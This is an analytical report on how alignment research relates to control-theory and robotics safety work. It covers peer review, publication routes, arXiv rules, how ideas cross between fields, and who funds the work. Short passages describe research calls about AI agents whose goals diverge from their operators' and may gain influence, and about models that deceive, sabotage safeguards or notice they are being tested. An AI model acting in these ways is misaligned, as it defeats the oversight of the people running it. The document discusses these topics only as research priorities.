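Reviewers may accept a narrower range of work than their instructions allow. The founders of the *Alignment Journal* complain that machine-learning conferences put too much weight on short-term gains in capability and too little on long-term understanding. The NeurIPS criteria don't require a gain in capability, so this complaint is about reviewers' habits. The founders also think that conference reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated, and that traditional journals often don't know the alignment literature or the problems behind it. However, the founders are launching a competing journal, and they give no count of rejected papers.

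In robotics, too, the organisers of *The Good Reviewer*, a workshop at ICRA 2026, argued that rapid growth in submissions makes it urgent to ask whether peer review still works well and is sustainable. They were concerned with the system as a whole, not the treatment of outsiders, but a reviewer with too many papers has little time to learn why a maze experiment might matter.

The most direct account of exclusion comes from the alignment side. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student working on interpretability describes applying for membership twice in 2020 and never getting a reply. A co-author who was already a member then contacted a moderator, who suggested posting on LessWrong and having the post promoted. The student and co-author declined. The student was listed as an author on their Alignment Forum post but could not answer comments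 there. This is one case, from before the site made submission easier for non-members in 2021, but the student already worked on a core alignment topic and knew a member, advantages a control engineer would usually have lacked.

Rejections for being out of scope are hard to study from public records. CoRL publishes the reviews of accepted papers and keeps rejected papers private. NeurIPS also publishes reviews of accepted papers, and gives rejected authors two weeks to choose whether to make theirs public. Those who agree are unlikely to be typical. Public records also omit papers that researchers never submitted because they read the scope rules and expected rejection.

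The *Alignment Journal* plans to address rushed reviewing by paying reviewers, most likely between $500 and $2,000 per review. Under one proposed schedule, an ordinary review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived within three weeks. The founders tried a simpler version for the proceedings of a 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, offering $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. Reviewers submitted their first reports promptly but were slower to respond afterwards.

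They also want many reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. According to the Alignment Journal announcement, the journal's homepage will show manuscripts under review, and researchers will be able to nominate themselves to review a particular paper. A control theorist who has never published alignment research could volunteer this way, though the editors would still decide whether they had the right expertise.

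## How are results published, and how fast do they cross over?

If the engineer with the drone filter had finished the proof and the test flights on 1 April 2026, the work would have missed this year's CDC deadline by a day. The IEEE Control Systems Society set the deadline for ordinary papers at 31 March, the same date as in 2025, when CDC allowed no extensions. If the pattern holds, the engineer can submit in March 2027 and present that December, about 20 months after finishing the work.

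The researcher with the maze monitor could have posted the result on the AI Alignment Forum within days, and the engineer could have released a preprint, a version of a paper that authors put online before or without peer review. Anyone could then have read both results in April, but the engineer would still have had to wait for something that counts as a publication.

### From a control conference to a journal

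An engineer who meets the March deadline gets a decision in mid-July, uploads the final paper by 18 September and presents it in mid-December, eight and a half months after the deadline. Robotics can be quicker. RSS accepted submissions until 30 January 2026 and announced its decisions on 27 April, and the conference opened on 13 July, five and a half months after the deadline.

Publishing at CDC also costs money. CDC requires an author to register, and an author or a qualified colleague to present the paper at the conference. The published version can have up to six pages at no extra charge, or up to eight for a fee. For an alignment researcher who knows nobody at CDC, the trip to Honolulu is probably a bigger deterrent than the page charges.

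A short journal paper avoids some of the waiting. IEEE Control Systems Letters takes submissions all year, according to its *Scope and General Information*, and posts accepted papers online soon after the authors send the final version. Authors could submit a paper to both the journal and CDC from 9 January to 17 March 2026, and one may accept a paper that the other rejects.

Control researchers often expand a conference paper into a longer journal article. The IEEE Conference on Decision and Control (CDC) also has a few sessions for journal articles, but its organisers excluded any article with a closely related conference paper. They considered only articles that one of three society journals, including *Transactions on Automatic Control*, had accepted between 1 June 2025 and 31 May 2026. The work will therefore have been accepted about 6 to 18 months before it is presented. Presenters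 don't gain a second publication, since only the title, authors and abstract appear in the programme.

This rule stops people from presenting the same result twice. It could also discourage a control researcher from trying out an idea on a machine-learning audience first, because it doesn't specify whether a non-archival workshop paper counts as a conference paper. Sharing the idea in a forum post or a preprint should still be allowed.

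### What each format costs an outsider

Alignment researchers often release a result several times. It may begin as a forum post or a report on an AI company's website, become a preprint, and then appear at a workshop. Most workshop papers are not archival, so the authors can collect comments and still submit the work to a conference or journal. An outsider may find three or four versions of one result, perhaps with different titles and numbers, and have to work out which to cite.

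Forum posts are free to read, but a control engineer who searches only IEEE's library will not find them. Authors can edit a post after someone has cited it, and an engineer who wants to build on a post may have to check its argument personally. But the engineer can ask the author a question on the forum and may get an answer the same day.

Control papers have a fixed text and a permanent identifier, which makes them easy to cite. However, *IEEE Control Systems Letters* is a hybrid journal, where some articles are free and others require a subscription, which alignment researchers who work independently or at small nonprofits may not have. They may also find the papers hard to follow, because the six-page limit leaves little room to explain the background.

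Preprints solve the access problem. IEEE allows authors to post them on approved nonprofit servers, their employer's website or their own. Once IEEE accepts the paper, the author has to replace the preprint with the accepted version or a full citation. IEEE does not list discussion forums among the permitted places, so an engineer who wants alignment researchers to read a paper would do better to post a summary on the Alignment Forum, with a link to the paper, than to post the whole manuscript there.

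### arXiv's limit of two submissions a month

Both communities use arXiv, a free preprint server whose volunteer moderators screen papers but do not referee them. On 1 October 2026 it tightened its limit on submissions in every subject. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) called the new limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. arXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and Boboris attributed part of the growth to AI tools.

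The preprint server now limits each person to two papers per calendar month and three active submissions at once, as Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media. Total submissions have not fallen so far. They reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

The limit applies only to the person who uploads a paper. According to the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), rejected submissions count towards it. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns to upload. A separate, looser rule covers revised versions of existing papers.

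The limit therefore most affects people who write many papers alone. A control laboratory that sends five papers to CDC on the same day would need three people to upload the preprints, a minor nuisance. An independent alignment researcher who writes up a small experiment every week would reach the limit by the middle of the month, but could post the rest on a forum. Some authors may benefit from shorter delays. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement Gault quotes that a small proportion of authors were submitting many weak papers and delaying good ones by days or weeks.

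Two other arXiv rules probably matter more to someone changing fields. Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). A university email address used to be enough. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt, so a roboticist with papers under computer science could add an alignment paper there. A control engineer who has posted only in another section might need to find an endorser first.

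The other rule concerns position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has considered position papers and review articles only after a journal or conference has reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). Ordinary research papers don't face this requirement, according to The Decoder. A position paper is a natural way to suggest that one field should borrow another's methods, so the rule could delay papers that try to connect control theory and alignment.

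### Sixteen ideas that moved between control and robotics

Once a paper is online, somebody in the other community still has to use it. Nasir lists sixteen ideas that moved between control and robotics. For each idea, Nasir looked for the earliest archival publication and the earliest that applied it to the other community's systems or problems. Seven of the sixteen are below.

| Idea | What it does | Origin | First use in the other field | Lag in years |
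|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | Breaks a long decision problem into smaller ones | Control, 1952 | 1986 | 34 |
| Kalman filtering | Estimates a system's state from noisy measurements | Control, 1960 | 1986 | 26 |
| Differential dynamic programming | Improves a planned movement in repeated passes | Control, 1966 | 2003 | 37 |
| Artificial potential fields | Steers a robot as if obstacles repelled it | Robotics, 1985 | 2001 | 16 |
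| Differential flatness | Simplifies planning for certain machines | Control, 1992 | 1993 | 1 |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Computes which states a system can get into | Control, 2000 | 2010 | 10 |
| Control barrier functions | Keep a system inside a safe set | Control, 2007 | 2015 | 8 |

Across all sixteen ideas, the median lag is about 15 years and the range is 1 to 37. Fourteen went from control to robotics. The other two, artificial potential fields and a method by which robot arms learn from repeating a task, went from robotics to control. The learning method took 15 years to become a general theory in control.

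Nasir warns that these cases are "illustrative, not a sample", chosen because they are well documented and connect scholars on the two lists of leading researchers. They exclude ideas that never crossed, and the fourteen-to-two split does not show the overall balance of exchange. The dates are also uncertain, because a targeted search can miss earlier uses. Nasir re-dated all sixteen rows after a reviewer found three badly dated ones in the first version.

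The three ideas from 2000 or later each took only eight to ten years to cross, but this may not mean that crossings have become faster, because the table excludes ideas that have not yet crossed. An idea from 2007 that needed 30 years, for example, could not appear until 2037. Nasir also declines to infer a trend, because the adoption dates are uncertain and the cases are not a representative sample.

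Part of the 34-year delay also arose because there were hardly any robots to apply dynamic programming to, not because the communities were separate. The method dates from 1952, nine years before the Unimate, an early industrial robot.

Slow publication cannot explain much of the delay either. Even the unlucky engineer's 20 months are about a ninth of the median lag. People who work in both fields seem to matter more. Nasir observes that many ideas crossed because the same people worked on both sides, and credits Ames, the CDC workshop organiser who appears on both lists, with helping to bring barrier functions to walking robots. If alignment works the same way, a few researchers working in both fields would do more to move ideas than faster publishing would.

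### Control theory in recent alignment and AI safety papers

None of Nasir's sixteen ideas moved into alignment research, but people have begun to propose such moves. In *Out of Control* (June 2025), Perrier argued that alignment research relies too heavily on observations of particular models and should adopt the formal methods of control theory. Perrier also proposed dividing an AI system into ten layers, from computer hardware to social governance, so that researchers could say where each safeguard acts and how it affects the others.

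Perrier illustrates the approach with a toy model of training:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = c·w(t) + noise

Here w is the list of numbers in an AI model that training adjusts, and u is the adjustment at each step. The output y is a safety score, such as a measure of toxic language, and c specifies how much each number in w contributes to y. One can then use standard control theory to choose adjustments that keep y near a target despite the noise.

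The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the safety score is a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers and that the researcher knows the weights. Neither is true of a real language model. Perrier presents the equations as a simplification and argues that control theory can still help estimate how much control people have over a system they understand poorly, but the toy model doesn't test that claim.

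Perrier wrote the paper alone, at a quantum software centre at the University of Technology Sydney, and released it on arXiv as a position paper. Four months later, arXiv's computer science section began requiring such papers to be peer reviewed and accepted by a journal or conference before they are posted.

*A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) took a more conventional route and was accepted by the *IEEE Open Journal of Intelligent Transportation Systems*. Its six authors come from control, robotics and vehicle-safety groups in Germany and California. They want general definitions of stability, robustness and sensitivity that engineers could apply to any AI system that learns from data. One obstacle they identify is that some AI research calls a model "stable" if it still works when the data change, while control engineers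 use the word for how a system behaves over time.

Transport engineers can easily find and cite the paper, but few alignment researchers are likely to browse that journal. Its subject is also fairly different from theirs. The review of related work covers safe learning, causality and changes in data, but not hidden goals or deception.

The 2026 guardrails paper by Ravi Pandya and colleagues went directly to a safety audience at the IASEAI conference. Of the three papers, it comes closest to a crossing in Nasir's sense, because it is in published proceedings and applies control theory to the kind of system that alignment researchers study. Perrier's paper is a preprint with a toy example, and Ullrich and colleagues mostly offer a framework for others to fill in.

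The Physical AI Safety Institute cites Pandya and colleagues, but it already works between the two communities, so the citation is little evidence of uptake in either one. It is unclear which community has taken up the other two papers, because citation indexes don't sort citing works by community. Somebody would have to classify those works by hand, much as Roytburg and Miller classified authors. Both papers are also only about 18 months old, and just one of Nasir's sixteen ideas crossed over that quickly.

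## Who pays for control and robotics safety research, and what do they ask for?

Robotics safety researchers need money for salaries and for equipment such as drones and motion-capture cameras. In the United States, much of it comes from the government. The National Science Foundation (NSF) mostly lets researchers propose their own questions. DARPA runs directed programmes, in which a manager sets the goal, the schedule and the final demonstration, then pays several teams to work towards the goal together. NASA and the research offices of the Air Force, Navy and Army also support control research. Other governments fund research through programmes such as the EU's Horizon Europe and Japan's Moonshot programme.

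Directed programmes are the most useful to examine because DARPA specifies what it will accept as a safe machine before anyone publishes a paper.

### Assured Autonomy, from the call to the aircraft

In August 2017 DARPA launched Assured Autonomy, a four-year programme on vehicles with machine-learned parts. In *Assured Autonomy*, Neema (2017), who managed the programme, explained the problem to prospective applicants using the example of a car's brakes. Engineers can show that an electronic brake is safe when a driver operates it, but not when a neural network controls it using camera images of the road. Neema cited a RAND report to argue that ordinary testing would take 11 billion miles of driving, 500 years and $6 billion.

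Safety engineers usually present their evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each claim about a system to the tests or proofs behind it. DARPA wanted assurance cases that stay valid after the machine leaves the factory, and its *Assured Autonomy* page calls this continual assurance. Under this approach, engineers establish provisionally that a design is safe, then keep checking and updating that judgement as the machine and its surroundings change.

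The call also limited safety to goals that someone could state in advance. DARPA (2017) promised evidence that a system could satisfy "explicitly stated functional and safety goals". This suits a drone that must not hit trees, but not a language model that may have learned a goal nobody thought to look for.

DARPA divided the work into four areas: verifying designs, building monitors that enforce limits while the vehicle is running, maintaining the assurance case, and supplying test vehicles and test problems. The suppliers could not also hold contracts in the other three areas, so the people who invented a method did not choose the problem on which DARPA would judge it.

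Neema gave example targets for three phases, lasting 18, 15 and 15 months. Applicants had to propose their own targets along the same lines.

| Measure | Starting point | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables the verification tools can handle | 10 or more | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learned components in the system | None | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Extra computing needed for monitoring | – | 50% | 30% | 10% |
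| Pieces of conditional evidence in the assurance case | – | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | A tenth | A hundredth | A thousandth |

The variables describe the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed. Conditional evidence holds only under certain assumptions, for example that the camera images resemble those in the training data. Nearly all the targets are for scale or economy. A team could meet them by verifying a much bigger system against the same requirements, and would gain nothing by asking whether those requirements were the right ones.

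Neema described an uncrewed ship as an example of a test vehicle. In the first phase, the teams would make an assurance case that the ship follows the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. By the third phase, a physical stand-in for the ship would trail another vessel that was trying to escape.

DARPA used an aircraft, an Army off-road vehicle and an undersea robot, and its *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes what they did at the end of the first phase. Boeing's small test aircraft had to follow the centre line of a taxiway and avoid obstacles. Its software detected an obstacle and steered around it. When something obscured the camera or added noise to the picture, the software stopped the plane until it could safely continue.

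The Army vehicle had to follow a planned path. To help it recognise obstacles, a learned component sorted its laser measurements into "ground" and "not ground". HRL Laboratories had verified this component mathematically. The undersea robot inspected a structure on the seabed without a map, and DARPA emphasised that it saved time and energy as well as navigating safely. DARPA gave no success rates for any of the three, and Neema said that the technology needed much more work before real-world use.

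Boeing, Northrop Grumman and the Army's ground-vehicle centre led the evaluations. Organisations like these might also adopt the tools, so the test problems came from people with a practical use in mind. Boeing's problem was relevant to uncrewed aircraft on airfields and aircraft carriers. In a paper on this problem, "safe" could reasonably mean that the aircraft stays on the line, goes around obstacles and stops when the camera fails. If the aircraft did these things, nobody had to ask what objective its neural network had learned.

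Some of the research was still close to alignment. *DARPA Assured Autonomy*, by vardhah, a researcher who worked with the Vanderbilt University team, lists testing for rare failures and detecting inputs unlike the training data. Both problems also arise in the maze, where an agent that has learned to go to the corner appears to work until somebody moves the coin. Neema had asked for monitors that detect such changes, but to get funding from the programme, the maze monitor's builder would have had to make it work on a vehicle.

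*Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* reports that the teams released their toolbox on an online platform for researchers and planned another release through the Pentagon's AI centre. It also credits the programme with papers at leading AI and control conferences and with an established community "in AI safety". At the time, alignment researchers also called their field AI safety and were building their own community with different funders.

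### What DARPA asked for next

DARPA credited Assured Autonomy with useful tools for verification, monitoring and recovery in its call for a successor programme, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022). But it complained that learned components still failed often in unfamiliar conditions. Retraining was the only available repair for a faulty network, and it might not work. A machine that keeps falling back on its safe behaviour also cannot finish its mission. Liu and colleagues' drone had a similar weakness, as it sometimes got stuck in front of an obstacle.

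ANSR's proposed remedy was to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules and facts. In its military test, a machine such as a drone would survey a crowded city by itself, work out who was friendly, hostile or neutral, and carry an "effects payload", a broad military term that can include weapons. A human would supervise the use of the payload. DARPA wanted strong guarantees of both collision avoidance and mission performance, so its idea of a trustworthy machine included completing the task.

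One team would act as an adversary and try to disprove the other teams' safety claims, for example by changing who appeared in a scene and how they moved. The goal was to keep the loss of performance below 5%. Alignment researchers test language models in a similar way, and this is a harder test than a demonstration on a known taxiway.

DARPA required every team to submit a progress report and a financial report each month, plus a longer report each quarter. That comes to 112 reports over 48 months, not counting those due at the end of each phase. Teams also had to hand over source code and technical papers. A university laboratory with administrators can manage this, but it would be a heavy load for two or three people at a small nonprofit.

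The sums are moderate by the standards of AI. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) reproduces budget figures for ANSR of $9.6 million in fiscal year 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026, about $47 million in total. These date from June 2025, so the 2026 figure was an estimate. The research institute SRI, which took part in both programmes, lists its share of Assured Autonomy as $2.02 million in *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* and its share of ANSR as $5.4 million in *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)*.

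DARPA began recruiting for another such programme in February 2026. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, defined assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability". For each conclusion, the system should automatically produce a proof that non-logicians can follow. The metrics for both phases require full verifiability and an error rate no worse than the best existing system's. The work lasts two years, with milestones every three months, and DARPA (2026) limits each award to $2 million.

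A directed programme depends a lot on its manager. Grosof, who manages CLARA, illustrated good explanations with a 2015 pilot from a paper on which Grosof was the lead author. The pilot checked compliance with a US banking regulation. A manager with a background in flight control might have used the word "assurance" to ask for something else.

CLARA also departs from the common robotics practice of putting a separate safety component, like the drone's safety filter, around a capable one. Grosof hoped to improve on this by putting guardrails inside the model, such as a rule against attacking a target too close to a school bus. Alignment researchers may find that aim familiar, though few of them would expect a proof of every answer.

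### Funders at control conferences

Control researchers can meet their funders at control conferences. At the Modeling, Estimation and Control Conference in October 2025, they could book ten-minute private conversations with speakers from government agencies and national laboratories. The organisers also scheduled four NSF officials and a Department of Energy representative to describe funding opportunities and how to aim research at them. In another session, NSF staff went through the review criteria and common mistakes in proposals.

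Quanser, which makes robots and drones for university laboratories, advertised free help with grant proposals. Its example was a paper on the security of self-driving vehicles. Quanser's grant team had helped develop the proposal, the Department of Defense funded the work, and the researchers ran their experiments on Quanser's machines. This help is convenient for a new professor with no laboratory, but it probably also favours projects that need Quanser's equipment.

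Marcello Canova and Jordan Berg, two of the NSF officials who spoke in 2025, were due back in October 2026. MECC 2026's *Special Sessions* scheduled them for 90 minutes on funding for dynamics, control and robotics. A regular attendee could get to know both of them over a few years, but an alignment researcher who only goes to machine-learning conferences would miss that chance and might never learn that their programme exists.

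NSF's interest in control extends beyond conventional machines. One of its early-career grantees, Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University, spoke at the 2025 conference on safe long-term interaction between people and AI. The agency has also funded safety research with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

Companies bring other problems to these meetings. In 2025 the industry panel had speakers from General Motors, Stellantis, Lucid Motors and the air-taxi company Joby Aviation. Three of their four talks were about batteries or charging, and none was about robots. A year later, the organisers invited Intel, the measurement company KLA and the Dutch equipment maker ASML to talk about making computer chips. These panels don't fund research, but students can learn from them where employers need engineers. For many control engineers, the alternative to working on robot safety is working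 on batteries, and alignment does not come up.

At IEEE CDC, three of the four organisers of a workshop on guiding spacecraft work for the research arm of RTX, a large defence contractor, and both organisers of a workshop on traffic signals are from a US national laboratory. One of the five organisers of a third workshop, on robots in safety-critical settings, is from Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories. That workshop covers how to keep a robot reliable when the engineers' model of it is somewhat wrong. It is the only one of the three about robot safety, so the presence of industry does not by itself show that companies are deciding what robot safety means.

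### Is there really no money for making robot foundation models safe?

Private investment is far larger than the sums above. The Physical AI Safety Institute counts over $18.7 billion, of which it attributes about $7.9 billion to companies focused on robot foundation models and $10.8 billion to makers of humanoid robots. Skild AI has raised about $1.8–2 billion, Figure AI $1.9 billion and the German company NEURA Robotics $1.7 billion. Companies grouped as "others" account for well over half of the total.

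The figure is best read as a rough total for the industry. It includes $1.23 billion for World Labs, whose Marble model generates three-dimensional scenes and does not control robots. Makers of humanoids also pay for motors, factories and sales staff, so the amount spent on making the models more capable must be much smaller.

The institute's other claim, that dedicated safety funding "rounds to zero", depends on what one counts. ANSR's entire budget would round to zero to the nearest $100 million. The claim also doesn't cover ANSR, which was not specifically about robot foundation models. The institute acknowledges a rich literature on the safety of robots with narrow tasks, the kind of work DARPA and NSF have supported for years.

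There are a few exceptions for robot foundation models. DARPA, NSF and Coefficient Giving all contributed to Robey and colleagues' paper, and the institute started with a grant from BlueDot Impact. Robot companies also spend money on preventing accidents, but the institute leaves that aside because it expects them to fix ordinary failures anyway, since nobody will buy a household robot that keeps breaking things. It is worried about models that do well in tests and then cause harm in use.

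With these exclusions, the claim is probably about right. Nobody seems to have found a funding programme of any size for that specific problem. But the comparison is between all the money a group of companies has raised and only the money labelled as safety funding, so the true ratio is less extreme than it looks. The claim would also badly mislead a reader who took it to cover robot safety in general.

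### AI Forge and alignment by another name

A newer government scheme, AI Forge, might have filled this gap. DARPA and NSF developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that works with AI companies on testing. DARPA's *AI Forge* page describes a forum in which universities, AI companies and agencies choose and manage university research projects. Eight leading AI companies and AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the research topics at a workshop in January 2026.

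DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 challenges, five each on interpretability, "AI control" and resistance to attack. It defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which most alignment researchers would accept as a description of their own field.

AI Forge covers alignment, even though none of its three areas has that name. One challenge is about training objectives that fail to capture what people wanted, and about learned behaviour that goes wrong in new situations. The coin in the maze is a standard illustration of the second problem. Another challenge is to develop secure enclosures for AI agents whose goals may have diverged from their operators'. A third includes tests for deception and for whether models notice they are being tested.

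However, it covers only alignment with an operator's intent in a military or intelligence setting. A researcher interested in how an AI system should treat people whose values conflict would find little to apply for.

None of the 15 challenges is specifically about robots either, although one mentions preventing physical harm by automated science systems. The best opening for a control engineer is probably the challenge on correcting an AI agent while it is running. DARPA wants a system that monitors the agent's behaviour, detects deviations and corrects them quickly using partial information, which is close to a textbook description of feedback control. But the suggested corrections include changing the model's instructions or taking away its tools, so the engineer would first have to learn how language models work.

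The awards are comparable to a share in one of the older programmes, but the projects are much shorter. DARPA originally expected to pay between $750,000 and $3 million or more for up to a year's work. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives a limit of $1.5 million for the first round, including overheads, and a fixed term of 12 months. Teams submit a five-page abstract, the best present their ideas at a "Pitch Day", and the winners demonstrate their results to the forum's governing council at the end of the project. DARPA provides access to computing and advanced models separately, which removes one of the obstacles the Physical AI Safety Institute complained about.

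In August 2026 the programme's site listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects, so it is too early to look for papers. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* already lists nine challenges for a second round. They include a new area called AI assurance, and one challenge is to maintain the case for trusting a system as conditions change. This is close to what Neema wanted in 2017, but it is no longer limited to vehicles.

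*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, recommended the scheme to alignment researchers as a way to get alignment research into government and military use. But the rules favour the institutions that control engineers already work in. Only US universities and military academies can apply, and project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Each university may submit one abstract per round, so a control laboratory and an alignment group on the same campus would have to compete for the place or write the proposal together. An alignment nonprofit could take part only as a university's partner, and only with approval.

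## Who pays for alignment research, and what do they ask for?

Before governments set up schemes like AI Forge, alignment researchers outside the AI companies relied mainly on philanthropy. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts Coefficient Giving's 2024 funding for technical alignment and oversight at around $12 million. In 2025 the funder expected to spend about $40 million in five months through one call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025). The two figures may cover different kinds of work, so they don't give a reliable growth rate. The $40 million is not far below the $47 million that DARPA budgeted for ANSR over four years.

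Governments and companies now pay for alignment research too, often through the same funds.

### Philanthropic, public and corporate money

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Wendy Schmidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, ran a 2026 call for research on "trustworthy AI". It offered two sizes of grant, one up to $1 million and the other $1 million to $5 million or more, for one to three years. Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* (2026) told staff about a smaller call from the same funder, offering $300,000 to $1 million for detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in language models.

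Two other philanthropic funders are well known within the field. The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, many to individuals, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

The main public scheme is the Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It began in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 grants, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That makes the average grant about £450,000. More than 800 teams applied, so fewer than one in thirteen succeeded.

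This fund combines public and private money. AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 backers, including British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, Schmidt Sciences, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Some backers pay for projects directly. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that a Canadian government-backed programme funded two of its projects. According to AISI's *How to apply*, each backer can also score applications by its own criteria, so an AI company could in principle help decide which outside alignment research goes ahead.

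Companies also fund outside research through joint calls with other funders. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes a 2026 call in which Google DeepMind and Google.org joined Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA to fund research on the risks of many AI agents interacting.

The companies' own safety teams probably cost far more than these grants, but their salaries and computing are hard to separate from other research spending. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models. *AuditBench*, for example, came mainly from Anthropic and its fellows and needed no grant application. Outsiders can share in that money only by taking a job or fellowship, or by working with someone who has one.

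| Call | Source of money | Size of grant | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Philanthropic | $50,000–$5 million | 6 months to 2 years for a typical project |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Philanthropic | Up to $5 million or more | 1–3 years |
| Alignment Project (AISI), 2025 | Public, corporate and philanthropic | £50,000–£1 million | 6 months to 2 years |
| Multi-agent safety (Cooperative AI Foundation), 2026 | Philanthropic, corporate and public | Up to $1 million | 1–2 years |

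### Applying to Open Philanthropy in 2025

Applicants to Open Philanthropy's 2025 call first had to submit a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy promised a reply within two weeks and urged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. The call was open to graduate students and to researchers who had barely thought about the topics.

Applicants who passed the first step sent a research plan, a timeline and a budget. Open Philanthropy recommended doing this within six weeks of the invitation and aimed to decide about two months later. An applicant who used all six weeks could expect an answer roughly four months after submitting the first 300 words. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call would usually be enough. By comparison, a team on ANSR had to send DARPA 112 monthly and quarterly reports after winning funding.

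Open Philanthropy's application was short, but applicants needed to accept, or at least work with, a particular view of the danger. It described two scenarios and warned that it might ask applicants to connect their projects to them. In the first, AI agents roughly as capable as people take over most of the work of office professionals within a few years. Some of these agents have acquired goals that conflict with their developers' goals and have enough influence in companies, governments or armies to act on them. In the second, AI becomes much more capable than people, and safety methods stop working because they depend on humans being able to check what the AI does.

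Open Philanthropy's own staff judged the proposals, and technical advisers helped choose the topics. Jake Mendel, one of the staff who makes these grants, previously worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, newcomers on the MATS programme can work under Mendel and others, process incoming proposals and draft part of a future call. A control engineer's proposal would therefore go to people who know alignment research well but may never have read a control engineering paper.

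Schmidt Sciences uses outside reviewers as well as staff. Its applicants must also plausibly argue that their work will meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. A proof that a drone avoids trees would not meet either funder's requirements.

### Do any of the 21 research areas include robots?

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, the detailed guide to its call for technical AI safety proposals, describes 21 research areas in five groups. The count below includes areas whose descriptions mention robots, control theory or the safety of any physical machine. It excludes "Control evaluations" because that area concerns safeguards against untrustworthy AI, not control theory.

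| Group | Areas | Areas that qualify | Nearest opening for a control engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 0 | Testing safeguards against a model that attempts sabotage |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 0 | None obvious |
| Model transparency | 7 | 0 | Monitoring a model's internal activity while it runs |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 0 | Estimating the probability of very rare failures |
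| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | A completely new plan for aligning superintelligence |

None of Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas concerns physical machines. The closest mention is in the main call for proposals, where Open Philanthropy observes that people trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets because of well-tested theories, and says it wants something similar for AI.

The work on rare failures should still look familiar to a safety engineer. If a model does something disastrous once in ten million conversations, a researcher sampling at random would need about ten million conversations to expect to see it once. Neema faced the same difficulty with self-driving cars.

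One standard solution is importance sampling. The researcher deliberately draws inputs that make the failure more likely, then corrects for having done so:

estimated probability = average of F(x) · P(x)/Q(x)

F(x) is 1 if input x causes the failure and 0 if it doesn't. P(x) is how often x occurs in normal use, and Q(x) is how often the researcher draws it. If the researcher draws an input a thousand times more often than it occurs in normal use, each failure it causes counts as a thousandth of a failure.

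Open Philanthropy was more interested in a method that models the patterns of activity inside the network and extrapolates from them to estimate how often a rare output would occur. Importance sampling worked better in the study it cites, but it preferred the newer method because some failures may be so rare, or have such complicated triggers, that nobody can find inputs to sample. This was one of its favourite areas for people with a strong theoretical background, so it was probably a control engineer's best way into alignment research, though the engineer would still have had to work on language models.

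Someone who wanted to use control theory more directly would have had a harder time qualifying. For example, Perrier's equations for steering a model during training are closest to the area on what training tends to teach a network. Applicants in that area had to avoid relying heavily on unrealistic assumptions and check their claims against real networks. Perrier's toy model does neither, so it would need a lot more work.

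A wider programme to rebuild alignment on control theory might have counted as a new "moonshot", but Open Philanthropy set a high bar for those proposals and admitted that it might lack the expertise to tell useful ones from misguided ones.

### What the language-model rule lets in

Projects funded under the call had to study large language models or produce insights that could plausibly transfer to them. This rule, which appears in the call's frequently asked questions, is its most important one for roboticists.

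The drone filter fails the first half of this test, and its inventor would have to argue that it passes the second. The maze monitor is a better candidate because Open Philanthropy wanted both small models that help explain large ones and monitors that read a model's internal activity. But the monitor's author would have to show why a result about a maze should hold for a language model.

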